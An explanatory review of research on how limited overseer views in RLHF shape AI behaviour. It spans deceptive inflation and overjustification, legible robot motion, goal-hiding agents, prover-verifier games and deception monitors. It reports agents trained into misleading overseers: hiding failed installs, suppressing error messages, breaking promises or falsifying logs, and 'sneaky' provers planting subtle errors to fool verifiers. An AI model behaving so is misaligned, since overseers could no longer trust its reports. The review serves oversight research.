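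Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrated both in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, a podcast interview with Filan. A child told to clean the house can sweep dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. Or the child can carry the broom through the living room on every trip, so that the parents watching television see that cleaning is under way. This is overjustification, because the cleaning takes longer and the parents don't want the interruption. Economists study costly signals, where people give something up to prove their own good qualities, but here the loss falls on the overseer. The agent loses no reward, because its reward is the overseer's estimate.

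Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything or to understand what the overseer believes. Trial and error during training can find both behaviours.

The main theorem is about a policy with the highest possible apparent return but not the highest true return. Compared with a truly best policy that doesn't also look best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so its J_obs − J is larger. By the equation above, its E⁺ − E⁻ is also larger, so it must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both. A higher E⁺ completes the definition of deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ completes the definition of overjustification.

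The theorem doesn't show how much value the overseer loses or which of the two behaviours will appear. Emmons also thought it would probably fail if the comparison were with some policy other than the truly best one. Filan suggested that a developer worried about an agent's mistakes might welcome overjustification, because the extra information could help them design the next agent. The formal model includes the harm to the current task from providing that information but leaves out any later benefit.

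### The NumPy example

Suppose the agent has installed Python and may now try to install NumPy, a numerical package. A successful installation is worth 5 to the overseer and a failed one −1. Default logging records only failures. Verbose logging also records successes, but the overseer dislikes reading the long output, which reduces the value of a success to 5 − r.

If the log ends after Python, either NumPy installed silently or the agent never tried to install it. Let t be the probability the overseer assigns to a silent success, and p the probability that an attempt succeeds. The table shows the results for p = 0.5 and r = 1. It omits the value of Python, which is the same for every action.

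| Action | True return | Apparent return, sceptical overseer (t = 0.1) | Apparent return, trusting overseer (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with default logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stop after Python | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Default logging has the highest true reward. But if the overseer is sceptical, RLHF selects verbose logging because a silent success earns little credit. This overjustification lowers the true reward by 0.5. If the overseer is trusting, RLHF selects stopping after Python because the overseer assumes that silence means success. This deceptive inflation loses the entire true reward of 2.

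Verbose logging looks better than stopping when p(5 − r) − (1 − p) is greater than 5t. The threshold is therefore

t = (p(6 − r) − 1)/5,

which is 0.3 for the values in the table. Below it the agent logs verbosely, and above it the agent stops. No level of trust leads to default logging unless success is certain. A silent success looks exactly like stopping and a failure looks worse, so default logging always has a lower apparent return than stopping.

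The overseer's doubt acts like the weight w on an explanation payment. For the sceptical overseer, proof of a successful installation adds 4.5 to its apparent value and carries a penalty of only 1. The agent would keep producing proof until r reached 3, where the true return falls to 0.5, a quarter of the return from default logging.

The formal definition of overjustification is broader than its name suggests, because it can apply even when the agent has shown the overseer nothing. When the agent stops after Python, it also removes the small underestimation error of 0.25 that default logging would have caused with the trusting overseer, so it counts as overjustifying as well as deceiving.

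In a second example, overjustification changes whether the agent attempts a task at all. The agent has installed graphics drivers and may try to install CUDA, software for running computations on a graphics processor. Success is worth 10, a logged failure −5 and a failure with the error message suppressed −6. If the chance of success is only 10%, the agent should stop, which is worth 0, because an attempt has an expected value of −3.5. But suppose the overseer sees a log that doesn't mention CUDA and thinks there is a 90% chance that it conceals a failure. Stopping then appears to be worth −5.4, less than the −3.5 for an openly logged attempt. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. If the overseer puts the chance of a concealed failure below five in six, the agent suppresses error messages instead.

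Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by simulation. They generated choices from a synthetic overseer who followed the assumed choice rule exactly, then fitted a reward for each state to those choices and computed the best policy for those rewards. They held p at 0.5 and varied the cost r and the overseer's belief. In the CUDA example, the agent's behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, the agent logged verbosely in four cases where the formula implies that it would stop, and these were the only mismatches.

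A probable reason is that the simulation gave each state one fixed reward. Before Python is installed, a failed attempt at NumPy looks worse than stopping by 1. Afterwards it looks worse by 1 + 5t, because the overseer may mistake stopping for a success. A single fixed reward can't fit both cases, and a compromise makes failure look too mild once Python is installed, which favours attempting NumPy. The apparent returns in the CUDA example contain no such conflict.

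### Correcting for the overseer's limited view

If developers knew the overseer's beliefs, they could treat each choice as a judgement of what the overseer thought had happened. Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four settings where ordinary RLHF had chosen a worse action. It restored the best action in three.

| Example | Chance of success | Overseer's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | With the correction | Best action |
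|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% that it hides a failure | Install, suppress errors | Install, suppress errors | Install openly |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% that it hides a failure | Install openly | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% that NumPy installed | Stop | Default logging | Default logging |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% that NumPy installed | Verbose logging | Default logging | Default logging |

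The correction failed in the first setting because the overseer's choices didn't contain enough information. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the choices depend only on the average value of the two kinds of success. If the overseer thinks the two are equally likely, adding 4 to the value of one and subtracting 4 from the value of the other leaves every choice unchanged. Training can then settle on values that favour suppressing errors. The same ambiguity exists in the second setting, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result there to luck. In the NumPy example the choices fully determine the true returns, so only the two successes there are solid evidence for the method.

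The overseer can't always solve the problem by choosing different rewards, either. In another of their examples, the agent can take action a, b or c, and c is best. The results of b and c usually look the same, but c occasionally produces a's result by accident. If the overseer gives more reward for results that look like b's, the agent chooses b, which produces them every time. If the overseer gives more reward for results that look like a's, the agent chooses a. If the rewards are equal, the agent has no preference among the three actions.

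The correction also needs a probability for every possible run given every possible log, which real people don't have. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes the overseer's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand is holding a ball. In an early RLHF experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a simulated hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew the evaluators believed this could treat their approval as approval of grasping.

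Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the true returns if the overseer's beliefs about the observations are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Instead of the overseer's exact features, the developer can use a richer model that meets the same condition, as long as its features translate linearly into the overseer's in a way that fits those beliefs. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and they leave testing to later work.

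### Effort moves to the measured task

Economists had already found a related problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores, which critics feared would draw effort away from encouraging curiosity and teaching creative thinking and communication skills.

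In their model, the worker divides effort between tasks at a personal cost. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance, and the worker increases effort on the measured task until the cost of a little more equals α. If effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring, a higher α reduces the unmeasured work. When measurement is exact, the best rate is

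α = B₁ − k·B₂.

B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured effort, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured effort, and k is the amount of unmeasured effort that one more unit of measured effort displaces. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 12 and k is one half, the best rate is 4, well below B₁. If k is 1 instead, the best rate is −2, so the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is useful. If the two tasks help each other, k is negative and the best rate rises above B₁.

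The problem is most severe when the worker cares only about total effort and can shift it freely between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a contractor remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without them. Any bonus for finishing on time makes an hour spent on speed more profitable than an hour spent on care, so the contractor stops taking care altogether. A fixed wage is better, because the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the owner asks.

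Some evidence from business fits the model. Fast-food franchisees, who own the long-term value of their restaurants, typically keep at least 90% of additional sales. Managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus for sales or profit. According to the model, a strong sales bonus would lead those managers to neglect assets whose value is hard to measure.

The model applies to an AI system if its work and its report compete for a limited resource, such as a fixed number of tokens. If the developer can score the report accurately but not the work, the best reward for the report may be much less than the report is worth, or even zero. But the fixed-wage result assumes that the worker will do some work without a bonus. An AI system trained on a constant reward learns nothing new, so the comparison works only for abilities it already has.

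Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered an employer with two identical workers. The employer does best by giving one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other worker the rest, with stronger incentives for the first worker. Rewards for measured work then don't draw effort away from unmeasured work, because different people do the two kinds of work.

### When seeing the action makes an agent conform

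Seeing as much as possible isn't always best for an overseer, though the NumPy example may suggest it is. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) showed that letting an overseer see an agent's actions, and not just their results, can make the agent ignore useful information. In Prat's model, the agent wants only to appear capable. It receives private evidence about the state of the world and chooses one of two actions, which succeeds if it matches the state. Neither the agent nor the overseer knows whether the agent is skilled, and the overseer updates its estimate of the agent's skill from whatever it can see.

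Suppose an engineer must say whether a machine has a fault. Faults occur half the time, and half of all engineers are skilled. A skilled engineer always detects a fault but can only guess when there is none. An unskilled engineer always guesses. The probabilities come from Prat's own example, which does not name the two states.

Suppose the engineer reports honestly, and the overseer sees the report and later learns the truth. The overseer then gives the following probabilities that the engineer is skilled:

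| Engineer's report | There was a fault | There was no fault |
|---|---|---|
| "Fault" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| "No fault" | 0 | 1/2 |

Reporting a fault is at least as good for the engineer's reputation as reporting none, whether or not one exists. An engineer who sees no sign of a fault will therefore still report one. In equilibrium, the report contains no information and is right half the time.

Now suppose the overseer learns only whether the report was right. A correct report raises the overseer's estimate of the probability that the engineer is skilled to 3/5, and a wrong one lowers it to 2/5. The engineer does best by following the evidence, and the report is right 5/8 of the time. The overseer gets better decisions and learns something about the engineer's skill.

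This happens only when one kind of evidence is a much stronger sign of skill than the other. If skilled engineers also recognised a sound machine at least 75% of the time, they would still report honestly even when the overseer saw the report, and seeing it would help the overseer judge their skill. Prat also shows that the more reliably an overseer observes results, the more safely it can observe actions, because the risk of a visible failure discourages conformity. He therefore argues that an action should not become public before its results.

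Prat notes that pension funds, whose investors discuss strategy directly with the managers, performed worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at yearly returns. This agrees with the theory, but the funds also differ in other ways.

Prat's result is compatible with that of Lang and colleagues because the two overseers reward different things. In the NumPy example, the overseer values the result, so a complete view would remove the errors. Prat's overseer rewards apparent ability, and seeing the action gives the agent another way to influence how able it appears. People who rate an AI system's actions may reward both. An evaluator who rates an answer highly because it looks like something an expert would write creates Prat's incentive, even if the evaluator can see everything.

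### Written reports and changing beliefs

In none of these models does the agent write its own account in words. In Lang and colleagues' work, the log depends only on what happened, so a verbose log can't record a success that never occurred. They deliberately leave out cases such as an AI asset manager that tells a client their investments are growing when they aren't. If the agent could simply write "NumPy installed" and the overseer believed it, the agent would have no reason to spend effort on real proof, so overjustification depends on evidence that is harder to fake than an ordinary sentence.

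The model also holds the overseer's beliefs fixed while the agent's behaviour changes. Lang and colleagues prove that the problem would disappear if an ideally rational overseer knew the policy exactly. In the NumPy example, such an overseer would take silence as proof of success if the agent always used default logging, and as proof that the agent never tried if it always stopped. Each policy's average apparent return would then equal its true return.

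Learning from experience may not be enough to correct an overseer's beliefs. Suppose a trusting overseer discovers that the agent has been stopping after Python and becomes sceptical. Further training then leads the agent to use verbose logging, which records both successes and failures. The overseer no longer sees silent logs from attempted installations, so nothing restores the trust that default logging requires.

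*RLHS* (2025) proposes a method for reducing misalignment in RLHF that addresses another limit on the overseer's knowledge. Users can mispredict what will happen to them after an interaction, so someone could see everything an AI adviser did and still approve advice that later turns out badly. Lang and colleagues, by contrast, consider only the value realised during the interaction.

Some indirect evidence suggests that training makes language models more responsive to what they think an evaluator rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares versions of a model that held opposite beliefs about what the grader rewarded. Early in reinforcement learning, the model broke an explicit promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Late in training the difference was much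 larger, and the second rate was only 9%. A test of falsifying logs showed the same pattern. These results concern dishonesty, so they bear more on deceptive inflation than on overjustification.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) extended the theory to agents that use language freely. A second model, the monitor, reads the agent's full record and describes any deception it finds. A fixed verifier checks the claim, rewards the monitor if the claim is right, and subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward. The developer doesn't have to specify the overseer's beliefs.

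Li and colleagues prove that if the verifier is perfect and the expected penalty exceeds the gain from deception, no equilibrium contains deception. The result still holds if the verifier's errors are smaller than half the reward for a correct accusation and the penalties remain large enough. In experiments with open models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the best alternative. It also raised the rate of success without deception by 15.3% on a search task and 39.8% on a shopping task, and the gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one.

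But the penalty applies only to deception. If it ruled out stopping silently in the NumPy example, the agent with the trusting overseer would switch to default logging, the best action. With the sceptical overseer, verbose logging would still have an apparent return of 1.5, compared with −0.25 for default logging, so the agent would go on overjustifying and an honest monitor would find no deception to report.

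## Experiments with robots and small agents whose actions carry information

An agent can disclose information without a log or a written report, because people and other agents draw conclusions from its actions. For example, as a robot's hand moves across a table, an observer gradually learns which bottle it will pick up. If the designer rewards the robot for making this clear early, researchers can measure any distortion in the path of the hand.

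### Reaching in a way that shows the goal

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two qualities of motion that people tend to assume go together. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer expects when they already know the goal. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. (Legibility here concerns only the goal, whereas the legibility of a written solution also includes how easily a reader can check it.)

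Suppose two bottles stand close together and a robot is reaching for the one on the right. The predictable reach goes straight to it, but at first looks much like a reach for the other bottle. A legible reach swings out to the right first, so that an observer can tell sooner which bottle is the target.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the mathematics. The observer expects the robot to move efficiently, at a low cost C. After watching the hand travel from its start S to a point Q, the observer gives goal G a probability proportional to

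P(G) · exp(−[C(S→Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)]).

P(G) is the probability before any movement, and V_G is the cost of the cheapest path to G from a given point. The expression in square brackets is therefore the extra cost of going to G by way of the path so far. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) · (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt.

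T is the duration of the movement, so the factor T − t gives more weight to the early part. Researchers still use this score. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), for example, applies it with path length as the cost.

As a simple example using that cost, suppose both goals are 4 units ahead of the hand, one 3 units to the left and the other 3 units to the right. If the hand moves one unit straight towards the right-hand goal, the observer gives that goal a probability of 69%. If it moves one unit sideways to the right, the probability is 77%. The sideways start lengthens the whole path from 5 units to about 5.5.

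The robot's exaggerated bend comes from maximising the legibility score, not from an explicit instruction to exaggerate. Goals that are closer together require a larger bend. If there are three goals in a row and the robot is heading for the middle one, the most legible path is straight, because any bend would suggest another goal. Maximising legibility can also have more serious effects than a longer path. In one simulated scene, it moved the path closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because this made the goal clearer.

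Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea on 432 people, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human. Some participants stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, the legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The difference between legible and predictable paths was statistically significant but explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

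Other participants rated how well each path matched their expectations. The straight path scored higher for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. The researchers then asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, and each described a different path. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other bottle. So a robot's estimate of the legibility of its motion depends on a guess about what a particular observer considers efficient.

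Another flaw is that, with two goals, bending the path further from the wrong one always raises the score, so an optimiser can exaggerate without limit. The formula assumes an observer who considers only the listed goals, and not the possibility that the robot is broken or doing something else. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how inefficient the path can be.

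In the 2014 paper, the researchers compared seven caps using responses from 297 people. Legibility rose as they relaxed the cap and was highest on average at a cap of 40. They then showed 90 people only the first half of a path. At a cap of 320, viewers were less confident about the goal than at 40 and more inclined to believe that the robot was heading for neither bottle. Relaxing the cap too far therefore made the robot's path worse and its goal less clear.

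### Legibility rewards in 2025 and 2026

Later studies turned legibility into a reward for single actions. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) studies teams with a framework in which an agent maximises a reward for how clearly each action indicates its goal. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot helps a user and tries to show which goal it thinks the user has. The score for an action a is

log P(a | inferred goal) − log P(a | closest rival goal).

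If a user pursuing the inferred goal would take the action 60% of the time, and a user pursuing the closest rival goal would take it 20% of the time, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. The score is negative if the action is more typical of the rival goal. The score uses the goal the robot has inferred, so a high-scoring action can clearly communicate a mistaken belief, which at least gives the user a chance to notice the mistake.

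A reward for legibility may not be enough to get the task done. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), an agent crossing a grid could convince the observer of its goal well before reaching it. The legibility rewards then became small, and the planning algorithm had difficulty finding a policy that worked. The researchers solved this by adding a second reward. Under the resulting policies, the agent made the observer more certain before heading for the goal.

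Some of this work lets the user decide whether to accept the loss of efficiency. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a policy that can move a robot either predictably or legibly, though the legible paths may be longer and less efficient.

The same score can also produce misleading motion. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), a planner maximises the score for a decoy goal, so the robot heads towards the decoy before turning to its real destination. The exaggerated reach for the right-hand bottle is also less efficient than a direct path, but it gives the observer a true impression.

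### Paying an agent to reveal or hide its goal

Dragan and Srinivasa's robot needs a model of its observer. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, did without one. They trained an agent, Alice, by reinforcement learning with the reward

R = task reward + w · I(A; G | S).

The last term is the mutual information between the action A and the goal G in a given state S. It measures how much someone who sees the state and the action learns about the goal. If there are two equally likely goals and Alice goes left for one and right for the other, each move reveals one bit, while going up for both reveals nothing. A positive w rewards Alice for revealing the goal, and a negative w penalises her for it.

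The first environment was a 5-by-5 grid with a possible goal in each of the top corners. The correct corner was worth 1 and the wrong one −1. With w at 0.025, Alice moved sideways immediately, revealing the goal with its first step. With w at −0.025, Alice went up as far as it could before turning. Neither change reduced the task reward, because several routes were equally short and the information term only affected which one Alice took.

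Strouse and colleagues then trained a second agent, Bob, that could see Alice but not the goal. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when Alice shared it. When Alice was trained with no information term, Bob's results fell in between but were closer to those with the sharing Alice, so most of the difference came from penalizing Alice for sharing rather than rewarding her for it.

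The second environment was designed so that Alice had to take a longer route to hide the goal. Alice had to collect a key before entering one of two doors. Each door's own key was on the shortest route but revealed which door Alice wanted, while a master key off that route opened both. Training alone with w at −0.25, Alice learned to fetch the master key in about half of the initialisations. This gave up some reward in training but helped Alice in a later contest with Bob, who had a shorter path to the doors. Bob had beaten or tied with Alice almost every time before, but now did so much less than half the time.

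With w at +0.25, Alice took the shortest route, as it did with no information term. The shortest route on this map was already the informative one, so this result doesn't show that rewarding disclosure is harmless. If the informative key had been further away, the same reward could have favoured a detour. Alice also receives the information reward at every step, so a large enough w would make it worthwhile to take extra steps that keep revealing the goal.

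### Paying for influence on other agents

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for changing what other agents did. Each agent's reward was αe + wc, where e is its ordinary reward from the game, c is its influence on another agent, and α and w are weights. Influence measures how far the other agent's probabilities for its next action, given what the influencer actually did, differ from those probabilities averaged over what the influencer might have done.

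Five agents played two games in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for each apple it collected. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. In *Harvest*, apples stop growing back if agents pick them too quickly. Agents that learn only from the reward for their own apples tend to do badly at both games, because each gains by letting others do the cleaning or hold back from picking.

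In one *Cleanup* run, a single agent received the influence reward. While the others wandered around waiting for apples, this agent stood still and moved only to go after one. An agent that couldn't see the apples could therefore infer whether one had appeared from whether this agent was moving. This behavior may have had a drawback, since an agent that stands still isn't cleaning the river. The published scores are totals for the group, so they don't show whether the rewarded agent collected fewer apples itself.

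The group as a whole did much better with influence rewards:

| Training | *Cleanup*, total reward | *Harvest*, total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Influence reward for actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence reward for messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence reward for actions, estimated by each agent | 392 | 588 |

Part of the gain came from letting agents take account of each other's actions, but agents with that ability and no influence reward still scored lower. The results are for each method's best settings, with five runs per setting. Jaques and colleagues also left out *Harvest* runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because one fewer competitor raises the group's total. When they adjusted the scores for equality between agents, agents with the influence reward still scored higher.

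A simpler test shows how the influence reward changes a single choice. One agent was trapped in a box, and another could either open the box or keep eating from an unlimited supply of apples. Trained on apples alone, the free agent never opened the box. With the influence reward, it opened it in 88% of runs, even though doing so earned it no apples. This helped the trapped agent, but the formula rewards any large effect on others, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might gain influence in ways that don't help anyone.

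They suggested that messages would avoid this problem. In the version with messages, each agent's network had one output for moving and another for sending one of a few symbols. The game reward alone trained the movements, and the influence reward helped train the messages. In *Cleanup*, the best setting gave the messages no game reward. For most of training, groups with this setting earned more than groups whose messages were trained only on the game reward.

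An agent can ignore a useless message, so a sender should gain influence only by sending something that helps the receiver collect apples. Agents that were influenced more tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. The agents met repeatedly, so a sender that misled others would lose its influence, but Jaques and colleagues note that this may not hold for a single encounter. The message and movement outputs shared most of the network, so training the messages could still affect the movements indirectly.

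### An expected plan or a better plan with an explanation

Communicating through actions is most useful when there is no other channel, as *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) notes. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) studied a robot that can also send messages and whose human supervisor has an outdated picture of its situation. The robot can follow a plan close to what the supervisor expects, called an explicable plan, or it can follow its own best plan and correct the supervisor's picture until that plan makes sense.

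In one example, a robot has to photograph part of a collapsed building while its commander looks at a map from before the disaster. Rubble blocks the route the commander expects. The robot can clear some other rubble and take a similar route, and then has to explain only that one passage is blocked. Or it can go through a gap left by a fallen wall, which takes less effort but requires three corrections to the map.

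The planner chooses the plan that minimises

cost of the plan + w · number of facts explained.

(The original formula puts its weight, α, on the extra cost of the plan instead, so w is 1/α.) In tests with this kind of map, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one fact. Fully expected plans cost 16 and needed none. If we treat these averages as three options for one task, the totals are:

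| Plan | Cost | Facts explained | Total at w = 1 | Total at w = 4 | Total at w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan | 5.5 | 2.5 | 8 | 15.5 | 30.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 18.5 |
| Expected plan | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The robot chooses its best plan when w is below 2, the compromise when w is between 2 and 7.5, and the expected plan when w is above 7.5. With the expected plan, it does almost three times as much work as necessary to avoid explaining two or three facts. This happens even though the robot never misleads anyone, since every explanation in this scheme replaces a false belief of the supervisor's with a true one. The extra work has the same cause as the coding model's switch to a simpler repair.

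*Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) gives a similar example, in which most actions cost 10, going through a door costs 20 and clearing rubble costs 50. When a message costs 1, the robot follows its best plan and explains it. When a message costs 100, it switches to plans that may be worse in themselves. A high message cost can be reasonable for a Mars rover with little bandwidth. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) points out that a plan can be best according to the person's corrected picture without being best for the robot.

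Chakraborti and colleagues tested the plans on 27 people, who had to judge whether each plan was the best possible and could give up a few points for an explanation. Participants asked for explanations less often when the plan was the one they expected, but still asked about a third of the time. They asked about equally often for the compromise and for the robot's best plan, since both looked wrong on the old map. The compromise shortened the explanation but didn't make people less likely to need one, so a developer who wants fewer questions would gain nothing by choosing it over the robot's more efficient best plan.

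### Showing teammates the intended action

In the card game Hanabi, players work as a team and see everyone's cards except their own. They can give a limited number of hints, and they also learn from what their teammates choose to do. An AI agent learning the game has to try random actions to discover better ones, but its teammates can't learn anything about the cards from random actions.

Suppose a teammate's best action is to play a card in situation X and to discard one in situation Y, and the two situations are equally likely. The teammate picks one of its four possible actions at random 80% of the time. If it plays a card, the probability of situation X rises only from 50% to 67%. If it never acted at random, the probability would be 100%.

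In *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Foerster (2019) resolved this by having each agent choose two actions during training. The game carries out the exploratory action, but the agent's teammates also see the greedy action, which the agent currently considers best. After training, the agents stop exploring, so the two actions are the same and teammates no longer need to see the greedy action separately.

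The first experiment used a two-player game where each player holds a private card. The players can always score 8 without communicating, but can score 10 if the first player's action reveals its card. The average score rose from about 9.5 to 9.97 when the second player could see the first player's greedy action during training.

In Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, the method averaged 22.06 with five players and 23.27 with four, while a similar method without the extra channel averaged 21.18 and 23.03. With three players, there was no significant difference. Hu and Foerster also trained the agents to predict hidden information about the cards, to encourage them to interpret what they saw. This helped with two players but lowered the average score with three, four or five.

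Informative actions improved the team's results here without any extra reward. A Hanabi player that reveals something useful raises the score it shares with its teammates, so the task reward already includes the value of the information. In *Cleanup* and *Harvest*, where each agent was rewarded for its own apples, an extra reward for influencing others helped the group. Rewarding disclosure is therefore more likely to help when someone can use the information to do the task better and the agent's own reward doesn't reflect that benefit.

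The extra channel in Hanabi is also more reliable than a language model's explanation, because the training program copies the greedy action directly to the teammates and the agent can't misreport it.

Distortion is also unusually easy to measure in the small environments, because their designers listed the possible goals or actions in advance and could count the loss in steps, points or distance. A language model may have reasons that nobody listed, and a reader may not know that a better answer existed. Language models also start with habits learned from human writing, while the grid agents learned from scratch, so the value of w that changes a route in a grid doesn't predict the value that would change a language model's answer.

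A robot hand that communicates only by moving often has to take a less efficient path to show its goal sooner. A language model can give its best answer first and describe it afterwards, so whether it gives a worse answer depends on how its training rewards the answer and the description.

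## Experiments in which one language model both answers and explains

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a developer treats this reasoning as the explanation and rewards its quality, the reward also changes how the model looks for answers.

### Training a prover against a small verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, measured how much accuracy a model can lose when it is also trained to make its solutions easy to check. At OpenAI, they trained a large language model, the prover, to solve grade-school maths problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. Both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. The prover wrote its working and an answer, and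 the verifier scored how likely the solution was to be correct.

A verifier that has seen only honest mistakes is easy to fool, so the researchers also trained the prover to fool it. The prompt assigned the prover a helpful role half the time and a sneaky role the other half. Both roles earned reward for solutions that convinced the verifier, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role.

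In each round, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. Then the prover started again from its original weights and trained against the new verifier. A trick that worked in one round became a training example for the next verifier, so the sneaky prover had to find another. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound, with a subtle flaw such as a sentence turned into the wrong equation.

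The aim was a verifier that accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover and that no sneaky prover can fool. Kirchner and colleagues proved that any stable outcome of an idealised version of the game meets both conditions, and that its helpful prover is always correct. So in theory, legibility doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But the proof assumes that the prover has unlimited ability and that the helpful prover's reward always ranks correct solutions above wrong ones.

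### Clearer solutions, fewer correct answers

For comparison, the researchers trained the same prover on correctness alone. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right.

To measure how legible the solutions were to people, the study had 75 contractors judge whether each one was correct within 45 seconds. The contractors saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, received no feedback, and worked for at most four hours to limit the effects of practice and tiredness. The study collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. People were slower on solutions from the correctness-only prover. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they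 also made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised solutions. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge with each round, and by the end people judged them as well as they had judged the original model's.

The researchers had to drop problems for which they had only correct or only incorrect solutions. The remaining problems may therefore have been harder for the more accurate provers, which would make their solutions look less legible. This can't explain the whole difference, because the helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge even as it became more accurate.

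Kim and Lee (2026) give final accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained on correctness alone in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. OpenAI describes the helpful prover's gain as half of the improvement available from correctness training, which implies that the original model scored around 40%.

Kim and Lee repeated the comparison with smaller open models, with Llama-2-7B as the prover and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. Correctness training raised accuracy from 9.6% to 57.0%, while the prover-verifier game raised it only to 22.3%, about a quarter of that gain. Their training curves for the game cover two rounds. Accuracy rose over successive rounds in the original study, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap. They didn't test legibility on people.

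### How a convincing error can earn more than a correct solution

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards. The main one compares the verifier's score for each solution with the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. In the helpful role, a solution that scores above average receives the difference as its reward if it is correct, and the negative of the difference if it is wrong. Any solution at or below the average receives −1, correct or not.

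The second reward puts correctness first. In the helpful role, a correct solution receives its verifier score and a wrong one receives −2, which is lower than almost any score. The third reward is the verifier's score alone. The table shows all three rewards for four invented solutions with an average score of 1.

| Solution, in the helpful role | Verifier's score | Main reward | Correctness first | Verifier's score alone |
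|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and very convincing | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Wrong but convincing | 1.2 | −0.2 | −2.0 | 1.2 |
| Correct but hard to follow | 0.6 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | 0.2 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0.2 |

The main reward is higher for the convincing error than for the correct solution that is hard to follow, as long as the error scores less than 1 above the average. Suppose the model can solve a hard problem only by an intricate method that the verifier scores below average. It would get a higher reward for a plausible method that scores 0.5 above average, even if that method were always wrong, because the penalty would be 0.5 instead of 1.

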